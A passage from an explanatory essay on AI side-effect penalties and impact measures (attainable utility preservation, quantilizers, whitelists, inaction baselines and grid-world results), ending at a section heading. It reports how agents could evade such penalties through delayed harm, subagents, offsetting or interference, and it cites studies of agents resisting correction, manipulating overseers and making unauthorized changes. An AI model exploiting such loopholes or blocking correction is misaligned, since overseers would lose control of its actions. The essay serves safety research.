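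Turner answered that he had designed the formula for superintelligent systems, where he expected power-seeking to be the main danger. He argued that such a system would know that breaking vases gets it into trouble, so it would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. He agreed that penalizing the agent's own reward was "wildly inappropriate" for ordinary side-effect problems. His reply works better for the vase than for the virus. The threat of being switched off gives an AI a reason not to break vases, but it gives the AI no reason to prevent an accident that would leave nobody alive to switch it off.

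Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the idea behind the formula made sense. He asked how an agent could work toward something over time without becoming more able to achieve it, since most useful early steps help by improving later prospects. An agent that avoided all such steps could only take immediate reward. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make lots of paperclips this month without upgrading the machines or increasing capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to a better steel supplier. Turner said these were good questions and that he still felt there was something in the idea, but he conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he wanted.

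Shah's questions are a serious problem for the convergence view. In the factory example, people understand the instruction because they already know roughly which improvements the owner would mind. If the formula needs that knowledge too, the penalty depends on some of the human values it was supposed to do without.

It also isn't obvious what the patches were converging on. They started from a measure that penalized side effects in general and ended with one that penalizes only gains in power. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) reported that researchers still had no agreed formal statement of the problem these penalties solve. It proposed one in which an AI knows only part of what its designer wants, and a side effect is bad if it reduces what the AI could later achieve under the designer's true reward function. By that standard, the final measure can fail to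 penalize a bad side effect, such as breaking a vase the designer wanted to keep.

### The argument from track record

Turner was also optimistic because problems that critics said doomed AUP had repeatedly turned out to be fixable design choices. For example, the stepwise inaction baseline stopped agents from rescuing a vase for the reward and then destroying it to get back to the baseline. He argued from Laplace's rule of succession that it would be surprising if the latest problem were fatal.

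Laplace's rule estimates the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If we count only the four repairs above, the chance that the next problem is fixable is 5/6. But a sound measure requires fixes for all the remaining problems. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next m problems are all fixable is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is 1/2 for five more problems and 1/5 for twenty. The rule therefore gives little support to the convergence view unless few problems remain.

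Armstrong used the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In his experience, people announced that an impact measure would work, he said he could break it, and he usually did. By Laplace's rule, he would be surprised if AUP were the measure that finally worked. He and Turner could both be right about the history. If each fix has a new problem that can itself be fixed, both of their records will keep growing, in the endless series that Yudkowsky expected.

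Laplace's rule also assumes that the attempts are alike, and these weren't. Two of the four repairs, ignoring immediate reward and dropping the penalty for losses, loosened a penalty that was too strict. Only the other two closed off ways for a powerful agent to escape the penalty. Easy problems also tend to be solved first, so a problem that remains after several rounds of repair is probably harder than average. Turner conceded this about the second-agent problem, though he thought the evidence was weak. In the discussion that followed, he said it was somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution.

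Some of the evidence counts against the critics. Armstrong said that AUP had been harder to break than usual, and he was surprised that the half that stops an agent from reducing its own power seemed to hold up. When another commenter argued from the record that there would always be more problems, Turner replied that he expected the patches to end because he thought the concept was right. His case therefore rests much more on the simple core than on the record. Even so, he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists, at least for the part of the problem about choosing the right objective.

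### Starting with a strong penalty

Even with a good measure, designers must decide how strong to make the penalty. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), Turner (posting as TurnTrout) worked out when they can safely start with a strong penalty and weaken it until the agent does something useful.

Suppose the agent picks the plan with the highest u − λI, where u is how well the plan does the task, from 0 to 1, and I is its measured impact. Suppose also that the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than the worst one that would still satisfy the designers, and that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, catastrophic plans have at least 10.

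A catastrophic plan can score at most 1 − 10λ. This is negative when λ is above 0.1, so doing nothing would be better. Once λ falls below 0.3, the best reasonable plan beats any plan below the satisfactory range, because its advantage of at least 0.3 outweighs its penalty. So when λ is between 0.3 and 0.1, the agent does something satisfactory and can't choose a catastrophe. The designers need only a lower limit on the ratio of impacts and an estimate of how much the reasonable plans differ in quality, not a list of every available plan.

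Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range of scales could be very small, and designers who lower λ by a fixed amount can still jump over it, as Lindner and colleagues described. With steps of 0.25, for example, λ could go from 0.32 to 0.07 and miss the whole safe range. Designers can prevent this by cutting λ by a fixed proportion. If they halve it each time, they can't skip a range whose top is three times its bottom. They also need a safe place to start, since a value like λ = 1 means nothing until they know the units. Turner suggested starting with a penalty that permits about as much impact as making one paperclip, then loosening the penalty in steps of that size.

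The tenfold margin is harder to secure. In the tank example, the plan to build a helper had only twice the measured impact of the careful plan, and the plan to delay the harm had none. A loophole is a catastrophic plan with a low measured impact, and the guarantee rests on the assumption that no such plan exists. The theorem therefore helps designers set the scale of a sound measure, but they need another reason to believe the measure is sound.

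By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about using impact measures to control very powerful AI, partly for reasons unrelated to loopholes. He told AXRP that even if companies could set exactly how much impact an AI may have, competition would tempt each of them to raise the limit a little further, and he expected somebody to raise it too far. He had also come to doubt that maximizing an objective was the right way to think about AI safety for advanced systems, and he later argued that trained models don't pursue reward. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has since given attainable utility preservation a more modest role, including an extended version as one of five strictly ranked objectives, with separate ones for deferring to people and for keeping the off-switch within their reach.

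## The view that hand-written patches are the wrong tool

Before Turner expressed doubt about maximizing an objective, Christiano wrote in comments on Arbital that maximizing a goal with an ad hoc penalty attached looked "totally doomed". He expected reasonable researchers to look for a different kind of system instead of repairing a design that plainly doesn't work.

### Predicting which changes people would mind

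Christiano instead proposed an agent that predicts, before it changes something, whether a person would call the change a problem if asked. It avoids the change if the answer might be yes. The designers only have to give the agent enough information to make this prediction, without listing forbidden effects or defining impact. An agent that predicts badly will suspect many harmless changes, and it should act cautiously until it learns more.

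The size of a change is one clue to whether it is important. Suppose the agent can't learn which changes are important but can recognize big ones, and 1% of big changes are important. Christiano argued that a reasonable learner will then predict at least as well as somebody who gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. If an important change does 1,000 points of harm (an invented figure), that crude rule subtracts 10 points for each big change, and the agent makes the change only if it is worth more than 10 points to the task. This works like a side-effect penalty, except that its weight depends on how much harm is at stake. With more clues, the agent can subtract less for harmless changes and more for dangerous ones.

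"At least as well" refers to average accuracy, though, and an agent that searches for the best plan doesn't pick average changes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 big changes are important. The agent learns that 1,000 of the changes affect people directly and that 90 of those are important, compared with only 10 of the other 9,000. Its predictions become more accurate than the crude rule's, but its charge for each of the 9,000 falls to about 1.1 points. If one of the ten overlooked changes is worth 5 points to the task, the agent will make it, but the crude rule would have prevented it.

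Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he had in mind a learned predictor that does well in simple settings and then generalizes worse than a crude rule. Christiano was concerned about the shift from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans might be optimized to look low-impact. Yudkowsky did fear something like this. An agent trained on labeled examples might learn a peculiar version of "low impact" that nobody had inspected, and could then fail in some odd case when it had more options, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. He wanted designers to understand the core of low impact so that they could tell what the agent had learned.

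*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical terms. A reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer, may be accurate on the responses it was trained on. But optimizing against it produces a different mix of responses, and its earlier accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate on those.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people can check only a limited number of things. He imagined ten checkers who could together do 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day. If the AI notices a catastrophic act but ranks it 1,000th on its list of things to check, nobody looks at it that day. By Christiano's figure, a plan with 2,000 big changes would contain about 20 important ones. If the agent couldn't tell which ones were important, a day of quick checks would reach about 4 of them. The agent could wait five days for the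 checkers to finish, but Yudkowsky expected any procedure strict enough to catch disasters to flag a huge number of harmless changes too. He and Christiano therefore disagreed mainly about how much can safely be approved based on the agent's predictions, without a person looking.

Recent models still do things people haven't authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the others. These figures don't measure prediction directly, because a model might correctly predict an objection when asked and still go ahead. But the models did worst on ambiguous requests, where Christiano's agent would most need to notice its own uncertainty.

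One way to build in caution is to lower the score of anything unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for a language model that writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The method subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward, which is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. This works as long as the measure of unfamiliarity is accurate, but a bad response that looks familiar can still be chosen.

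Yudkowsky bet that the agents Christiano favored, which act on predictions of human approval, would also maximize something over a rich set of options once somebody filled in the details. If he was right, the search pressure moves from the penalty formula to the predictor, and the agent ends up with plans that the predictor wrongly rates as acceptable to people.

### Learning what the patches have in common

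Armstrong proposed keeping the patches but using them as examples. From separate bans on breaking white, blue and red vases, the cleaning robot would infer that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first ban requires some learning, since the robot must recognize a white vase in any room or light.

He hoped this would extend much further, so that an AI could infer from patches about other matters that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any manageable set of patches would be enough. He also worried that the AI might simply learn to manipulate the people writing them.

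One commenter was optimistic because neural networks often generalize well. A rule against breaking vases is also simpler than one with an exception for certain colors, so a learner that prefers simple rules should learn it. Another commenter replied that this preference helps only if the intended rule is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that pressing the button produces reward, and an AI that learns this will try to control the button.

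Patches are also all examples of what not to do. A robot that never touches anything satisfies all of them. To learn where the boundary lies between acceptable and unacceptable changes, it also needs examples of changes that people accept. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found a related limit in small language-model agents trained on negative examples. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions had learned to ask. The paper concludes that agents have to learn to ask from positive examples.

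Learning theory gives a rough idea of how many examples the agent would need. Suppose it considers H possible rules, one of which is correct, and keeps a rule that fits every example of both kinds. To be 95% sure that this rule is wrong in no more than 1% of cases, it needs about

(ln H + 3) / 0.01

examples. With a million possible rules, that is about 1,700. But if acceptability could depend in any way at all on twenty yes-or-no features of a plan, the number of possible rules would be 2 to the power 2²⁰, and the agent would need about 73 million examples. Learning from patches is therefore practical if the designers' meaning has a fairly simple core, and hopeless if it is arbitrary. This is the same uncertainty that divides Yudkowsky and Turner over formulas.

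The calculation also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. Patches are based on plans that earlier, weaker agents proposed, so the assumption fails for a more capable agent. Even if it held, an agent that compares 10,000 plans using a rule with a 1% error rate would misjudge about 100 of them, and it has a reason to prefer the harmful ones that the rule permits. Armstrong's method could make each patch cover much more, but the agent's search would then favor plans that the learned rule wrongly permits.

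### Permitting only plans known to be safe

A patch removes one group of plans and leaves everything else available, including plans nobody has thought of. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested using a whitelist instead, so that the AI would work only within conservative categories of strategies that people had actively approved.

In the tank example, the designers would approve the filter. If a more capable agent thinks of building a machine to open the valve, it can't use that plan because it isn't on the approved list. A larger set of options therefore creates no new danger by itself, which is the main advantage over a penalty.

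In 2018 Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, turned this idea into a planning method. They describe the world by a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features and must leave others alone. It treats any feature it is unsure about as forbidden. It then solves

maximize Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a), with x(s,a) = 0 in every state s where a forbidden feature has changed

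Here x(s,a) is how often the agent expects to take action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and r(s,a) is the task reward. Further equations keep these frequencies consistent with how the world works. There is no penalty scale to tune, because a forbidden change stays forbidden however much task reward it would bring.

A whitelist can make the agent less useful. As Zhang and colleagues point out, there may be no plan that changes only permitted features, or the only one may be needlessly slow. Designers would then have to approve broader categories, and the agent would still search for the best plan inside them. Because the whitelist rules out other plans, that search concentrates on whatever the loose wording of the categories allows. For example, "pump the water out through a filter" might include running the pump so fast that the filter bursts.

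### Asking which features may change

An agent that treats everything uncertain as forbidden can recover some usefulness by asking the user questions. Asking about every feature would be too tedious, so Zhang and colleagues worked out which questions are worth asking.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and gets it dirty. On two slower routes, the robot moves one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile, and then opens an inner door. The slowest route goes around the boxes and through the same door. The robot doesn't know whether the user minds about the carpet, the boxes or the door.

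The robot first finds its best route without restrictions, which crosses the carpet. It then assumes the carpet is off limits and finds the next-best route. It repeats this process until new restrictions reveal no new features it might want to change. A third box and another door are not on any of these routes, so it has no reason to ask about them. If it asks about the carpet and the inner door and learns that it may open the door, it already has one safe route, the slowest. It can stop there or ask about the boxes to find a faster one.

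If the user will answer only one question, covering a fixed number of features, the agent calculates the most it could lose by asking each possible question instead of a better one. It then picks the question with the smallest such loss. Zhang and colleagues tested this method in 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. It also beat a greedy method, most clearly when the agent could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, covers agents that start without a plan they know is safe. These agents ask about as few side effects as possible until they find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

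This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about the ten checkers, because the agent uses their time only for questions that could change its plan. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its world and that the list of features covers everything the user cares about. If the tank robot's list includes the river's color but not its acidity, the robot will never ask about acidity and can acidify the river without breaking a rule. The rules push the agent's search toward plans that change features missing from the list. If the agent gains by influencing the people it asks, its search can also lead to plans that influence their answers.

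### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed weakening the search itself. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Taylor's "quantilizer" starts with a base distribution of actions, which could reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top few percent. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

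A quantilizer limits expected harm without anyone having to describe the harm. A 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. For a q-quantilizer, the factor is 1/q. Actions that a person would never take have zero probability in the base distribution, so the quantilizer never takes them either.

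Suppose that workers emptying the tank use the filter 96.9% of the time, open the valve 1% of the time, set a timer 1%, get somebody else to open the valve 1%, and build the machine 0.1%. With the task rewards and penalized scores from the tank example, the chance of choosing a plan that pollutes the river is as follows:

| How the agent chooses | Task reward only | Penalty with delay and human routes patched |
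|---|---|---|
| Copies the workers | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 31% | 1% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100% | 10% |
| Takes the best plan | 100% | 100% |

The patched penalty fails completely with an agent that takes the highest-scoring plan, which is the machine. The 0.1-quantilizer does badly when it uses the task reward alone. Combining the two reduces the chance of pollution to 1%, which is lower than for the workers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, for language models, weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward can't withstand very strong optimization, so developers need to work on both. On this view, patches are still useful but no longer have to be perfect.

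The risk adds up, however. If the agent empties fifty tanks and chooses independently each time, a 1% risk per tank becomes about a 40% chance that it pollutes at least once. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations quantilizers handle poorly. Quantilizers are also weak at tasks people rarely manage. If only one human attempt in a million would succeed, the agent has to pick from roughly the top millionth of attempts, and the guarantee then allows expected harm up to a million times the base level.

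Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on how the stated goal is wrong. It holds if the goal can overrate plans by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a pinball player could score in an unintended way by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than a standard optimizer on all three tasks. They did substantially better than simple imitation of the human demonstrations on one task, at the strictest setting, but somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

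A very similar approach works for language models. A common method generates N responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, but as N grows, that response is more likely to be one the reward model overrates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that picking at random from the top 1/M of the responses stops this problem from growing with N. If M is 10 and N is 1,000, the system picks at random from the best 100. The possible error still grows with M, so stricter selection weakens the guarantee.

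Quantilization depends on its base distribution. Nobody can write down how likely a careful person is to take every possible action, so designers would probably train a model to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a closely related method that penalizes an agent for deviating from such a model. They found that the agent can exploit the model in unfamiliar situations. The model hasn't seen what people do there, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take.

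Cohen and colleagues proved that after a simple, unprecedented event, an agent can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to an idealized imitator, however safe the people the imitator learned from are. More training data helps only extremely slowly. When they trained a language model to earn reward while staying close to an imitator, it exploited the fact that the imitator rarely rules out simple behavior, with bad but not catastrophic results. They suggested using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they had no practical way to build one.

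A quantilizer reduces search pressure by an amount that designers can set. Its safety then depends on the base distribution, which is least reliable in new situations, where hand-written penalties also tend to fail.

### Treating the true goal as something revealed later

The last proposal still has the agent maximize reward but makes it uncertain about its goal. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe a game in which the designer knows the true reward function and the agent has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The designer reveals the true one at a random time. Until then, the agent has to act well without knowing which reward function it will have to maximize.

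The paper proves that the best strategy balances two quantities, the average reward before the reveal and the ability to pursue whichever goal the designer then announces. If the designer has the same chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the agent can treat the game as an ordinary problem with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p)·R̄(s) + p·V̄(s)

and a heavier discount on later rewards. R̄(s) is the average reward of state s across the possible goals. V̄(s) is the average of the most that the agent could earn from s onward once it knew which goal was true. The second term does much the same work as attainable utility preservation, but it follows from the agent's uncertainty, so designers don't have to add it as a penalty.

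In an invented example, a robot gains 3 points by breaking a vase on its way across a room, and one in five possible goals requires an intact vase worth 20 points. If the robot is about to learn its goal, breaking the vase loses it 4 points on average, so it walks around the vase. If the designers give such goals a probability of only one in ten, the average loss is 2 points, and the robot breaks the vase. The designers therefore have to give the true goal a reasonable probability, though they don't have to identify it, and the paper acknowledges that the distribution over goals is hard to specify.

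Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used the game to compare an AUP agent with an ordinary agent in two grid worlds. They tested the agents on 1,000 random goals, revealing the goal after ten steps. In a world where an agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% of the goals. In a world where an agent can bump into a passing person, it scored higher on only 49%, though its average score was still slightly better. It did far better in both worlds when the true goal penalized the side effect, as expected, since researchers designed AUP to pass such tests.

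Within the game, the agent gains nothing by looking for a loophole, because keeping its options open earns it the most reward. Its search could instead exploit failures in the game's assumptions, which include that the designer reveals the true goal completely and correctly, and that the agent can't affect when this happens. The longer the agent expects to wait for correction, the less its future options count, and if it expects no correction at all, it does best by maximizing its average reward straight away. The paper also warns that an agent that shares a world with people might prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or might go so far away that they can't easily reach it.

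## Delayed effects and the choice of baseline

The three views imply different outcomes when researchers keep repairing a penalty, and repairs to the baseline are the best documented. If each patch leads to the next gap, every new baseline should bring a new fault, but if the patches converge, the faults should become fewer and easier to fix. This section orders the versions by what each one repairs, which only roughly matches the order in which they were proposed.

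### The starting state and the sushi belt

Comparing the world with its starting state works well if only the agent changes things. But most environments also change by themselves, and Turner and colleagues note that this baseline can penalize the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show how an agent might respond to such changes. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, so the penalty rises. To avoid this, the agent pushes the dish off the belt. This is called interference: the agent stops a change it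 did not cause because the penalty counts that change.

Without a penalty, the agent would have no reason to touch the sushi. The penalty creates the fault, so a stronger penalty doesn't help. In a note added to her 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna warns that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable, which is the stasis problem Yudkowsky described.

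### Doing nothing from the start

The inaction baseline removes this fault. The person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the term that discourages side effects left, any policy scores better than doing nothing. The paper's own term rewards the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but only as far as an idle agent could have achieved them. The paper proves that this term never creates an incentive to interfere in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. In such a world, the term also gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The proof covers every plan, including plans nobody has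 thought of, so it is stronger evidence than a passed test.

Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that the definition specifies only what an agent without a task should do, not how the penalty should rank plans once the agent has a task. Krakovna agreed that it wasn't the final answer.

The theorem also leaves out chance. Suppose a person walks into a room in 10% of cases and knocks over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person nor break the vase itself. If the penalty compares only the overall probability of a broken vase, the agent could stop the person every time, break the vase itself in one in nine of the remaining cases, and keep the probability at 10%. Comparing the two worlds case by case would reveal a difference in 20% of cases. But that kind of comparison fails in Armstrong's hurricane example, where it made an ordinary action look worse than taking control of the weather.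 Krakovna and colleagues suggested using the same random numbers in both worlds, but could see how to do this only in a simulator. Lindner and colleagues instead recommended comparing probabilities, and knew of nobody who had built a penalty that does so. This repair for chaotic weather can again let the agent break the vase without a penalty.

The inaction baseline also has a fault that the starting state didn't have. In another grid world, a vase is moving toward the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent has saved it, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase safely on the floor loses 15 points. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three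 steps later, it loses only about 3 points and still keeps the 50. Undoing effects to get back toward the baseline is called offsetting, and here it undoes the rescue that the task was meant to achieve.

### A vase that breaks two steps later

The stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing, removes the reason to put the vase back. The agent incurs only one penalty for saving the vase, in the same step that it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the safe vase.

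But everything else the agent has done becomes part of the baseline too, including harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the agent puts a safe vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Let the value be 1 while the agent can still keep the vase whole and 0 once it is broken. If the agent does nothing further, the two worlds develop like this:

| Steps after the action | Agent put the vase on the belt | Agent did nothing instead | Difference |
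|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (intact, on the belt) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 (intact, near the end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 (broken) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and later | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain stepwise penalty uses only the first row, so it is 0. One step later, the baseline starts with the vase already on the belt. The vase then breaks whether or not the agent does anything, so the penalty is 0 again, and the agent is never penalized for breaking the vase.

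The repair is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designers run one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compare the two. Turner and colleagues compared them only at the ninth step of the run. This detects the broken vase as a difference of 1, but it would miss anything that breaks on the tenth step and could miss temporary damage that is over by the ninth.

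Krakovna and colleagues instead compared the rollouts at every future time. For each source of value x, which is a state to reach in relative reachability and a reward function in AUP, they calculated a rollout value:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps after s if the agent does nothing, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Vₓ(sₖ) is how well the agent could reach or achieve x from there. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes all the weights add up to 1. The deviation measure then compares rollout values instead of present values:

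d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s))

The weights wₓ set how much each source of value counts. In standard relative reachability, the function f keeps only losses, while in AUP it takes the absolute change. For the vase, the weights of the rows from step 2 on add up to γ², so with γ = 0.99 the penalty for putting the vase on the belt is 0.98, almost as much as for smashing it immediately.

The off-switch test shows how much a rollout can change the penalty. With survival as the only other goal and Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for immediately disabling the switch is 1 if it is calculated one step ahead, but would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down. Of the seven agents they compared, only AUP with rollouts got the best outcome in all five of their small worlds, including this one.

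The discounted sum penalizes harm however late it occurs, but a long enough delay still makes the penalty small. In the tank example, putting the valve on a timer earned 9.5 and did 8 units of harm. If the harm begins n steps later and is permanent, that plan now scores 9.5 − 8γⁿ, compared with 5 for the careful plan. With γ = 0.99, the timer plan scores higher once the delay reaches 58 steps, assuming the agent loses no task reward by waiting longer. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this to 576 steps, but it also reduces the penalty for temporary harm relative to permanent harm. Pollution that begins at once and clears after 100 steps counts for 63% as much as permanent pollution when γ = 0.99, but only 10% as much when γ = 0.999. The patch makes the loophole much smaller, but the best harmful plan is still the old one with a longer timer.

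### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested all combinations of three baselines and three deviation measures. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores a separate estimate for each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 rounds, choosing fewer actions at random over time and none in the last 1,000. They measured performance over the final 100 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. For each penalty, they used the strength that performed best.

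Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one in which a box blocks the agent's path. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and can still move it afterwards. After either route, the agent can't return to the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

In the results, 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it showed the unwanted behavior that each world was built to test. "Unreachability" is the crude measure based only on how easily the agent can get back to the baseline.

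| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | Unreachability | No interference | Near 1 | 0 |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or AUP | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Near 1 | 0 if distance counts | 0 |
| Inaction | Relative reachability or AUP | Near 1 | 0 in most versions | Near 1 |
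| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Unreachability | Near 1 | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Relative reachability or AUP | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The stepwise baseline with rollouts did well in all three worlds when combined with either of the better measures. But as the first row shows, the agent already behaved well with the sushi and the vase without a penalty, so a good score in those two worlds mainly shows that the penalty no longer causes bad behavior itself. Only the box tests whether the penalty prevents harm that the agent would otherwise do, and the result there depended entirely on the deviation measure, not on the baseline.

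One version of the plain inaction baseline also passed every test. It used relative reachability, counted only losses and ignored how many steps it takes to reach a state. The agent can always put a saved vase back on the belt, so saving it puts nothing out of reach and incurs no penalty to offset. This repair has a drawback too, because the penalty no longer counts damage that the agent could eventually undo, even a mess that would take a year to clean up.

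The crude measure passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline by accident. The agent can't get back to the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't influence the agent's choices. On AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the grid world. She also recalled that in her first version of the vase world, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off to collect the reward. She fixed this by having the vase move ahead of the agent, so the agent could never catch up with it a second time. She called this fix a bit of a hack and said the behavior would probably return in a more realistic world.

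These worlds can't show whether the patches are close to complete. Researchers built each world around a fault they already knew about. The agent had a perfect simulator for the effects of doing nothing, and the exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in much larger worlds. The agent's options also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments don't test Yudkowsky's prediction that gaps appear as an agent becomes more capable. No task required the agent to start a harmful process on the way to its goal, and rollouts turned out to fail in that situation.

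### The jump, the open door and the moving car

A rollout models the agent as taking one action and then doing nothing forever. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing, so the rollout models a harmless jump as a fall.

This can lead the agent to pollute, as well as making it timid. In the tank example, suppose the filter will burst and spill the dirty water unless somebody changes it every hour. The agent intends to change it, but in the rollout nobody does. Starting the pump therefore incurs a penalty for all 8 units of harm, and the careful plan's score drops from 5 to −2. If the penalty also counts all the harm done by the timer and the worker, the best plan left is to open the valve, which scores 2. The penalty leads to pollution here because it overcounts the harm of the safe plan, even though it doesn't overlook any harm.

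Lindner and colleagues suggested having the rollout follow the agent's own policy instead, so that it would include the landing or the new filter. Rollouts can also undercount effects, for example if the agent builds a subagent, a second system that keeps acting while the agent is idle.

The next problem arises when a useful action sets off harm that the agent could still prevent. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to leave the house for the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so the designers want the agent to close the door behind it.

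When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent incurs a penalty of, say, 1 point. Once it is outside, the baseline includes the open door and the vase that is about to break. Walking away then adds no penalty, and closing the door doesn't remove the first point. Under relative reachability, which counts only losses, the total is 1 either way, and the agent saves a step by leaving the door open. Under AUP, which counts any change from the baseline, saving the vase adds another point, so closing the door doubles the total penalty.

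*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more serious case. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. Farther along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop.

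Armstrong commented under that post that the example shows that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. This inconsistency also limits how much a better rollout could help. If the rollout follows the agent's own plan, a plan that includes closing the door carries no penalty for the vase. But once the agent is outside and plans again, it can save a step by leaving the door open, and the penalty doesn't prevent this.

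After two patches, Krakovna and colleagues therefore stopped recommending the stepwise baseline and went back to the one before it, the inaction baseline that runs from the start. In that baseline the door was never opened and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But the agent also has a reason, once again, to put a rescued vase back on the belt, and the researchers looked for another way to deal with that fault.

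Both baselines assume that doing nothing has a sensible outcome. Krakovna and colleagues noted that in the winding-road case, the car crashes if the agent does nothing, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The stepwise baseline has this problem throughout the drive. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that the inaction baseline also has it if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

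They concluded that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues disagreed. They wanted the baseline to represent only what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for bad outcomes it didn't cause. The coffee is a problem for both views, because if everything in the car is destroyed by default, the agent isn't penalized for destroying any of it. A baseline of following the road would work better, but that rule only applies to driving, and a penalty is much less attractive if it needs a new rule for each task.

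### Which effects the agent should undo

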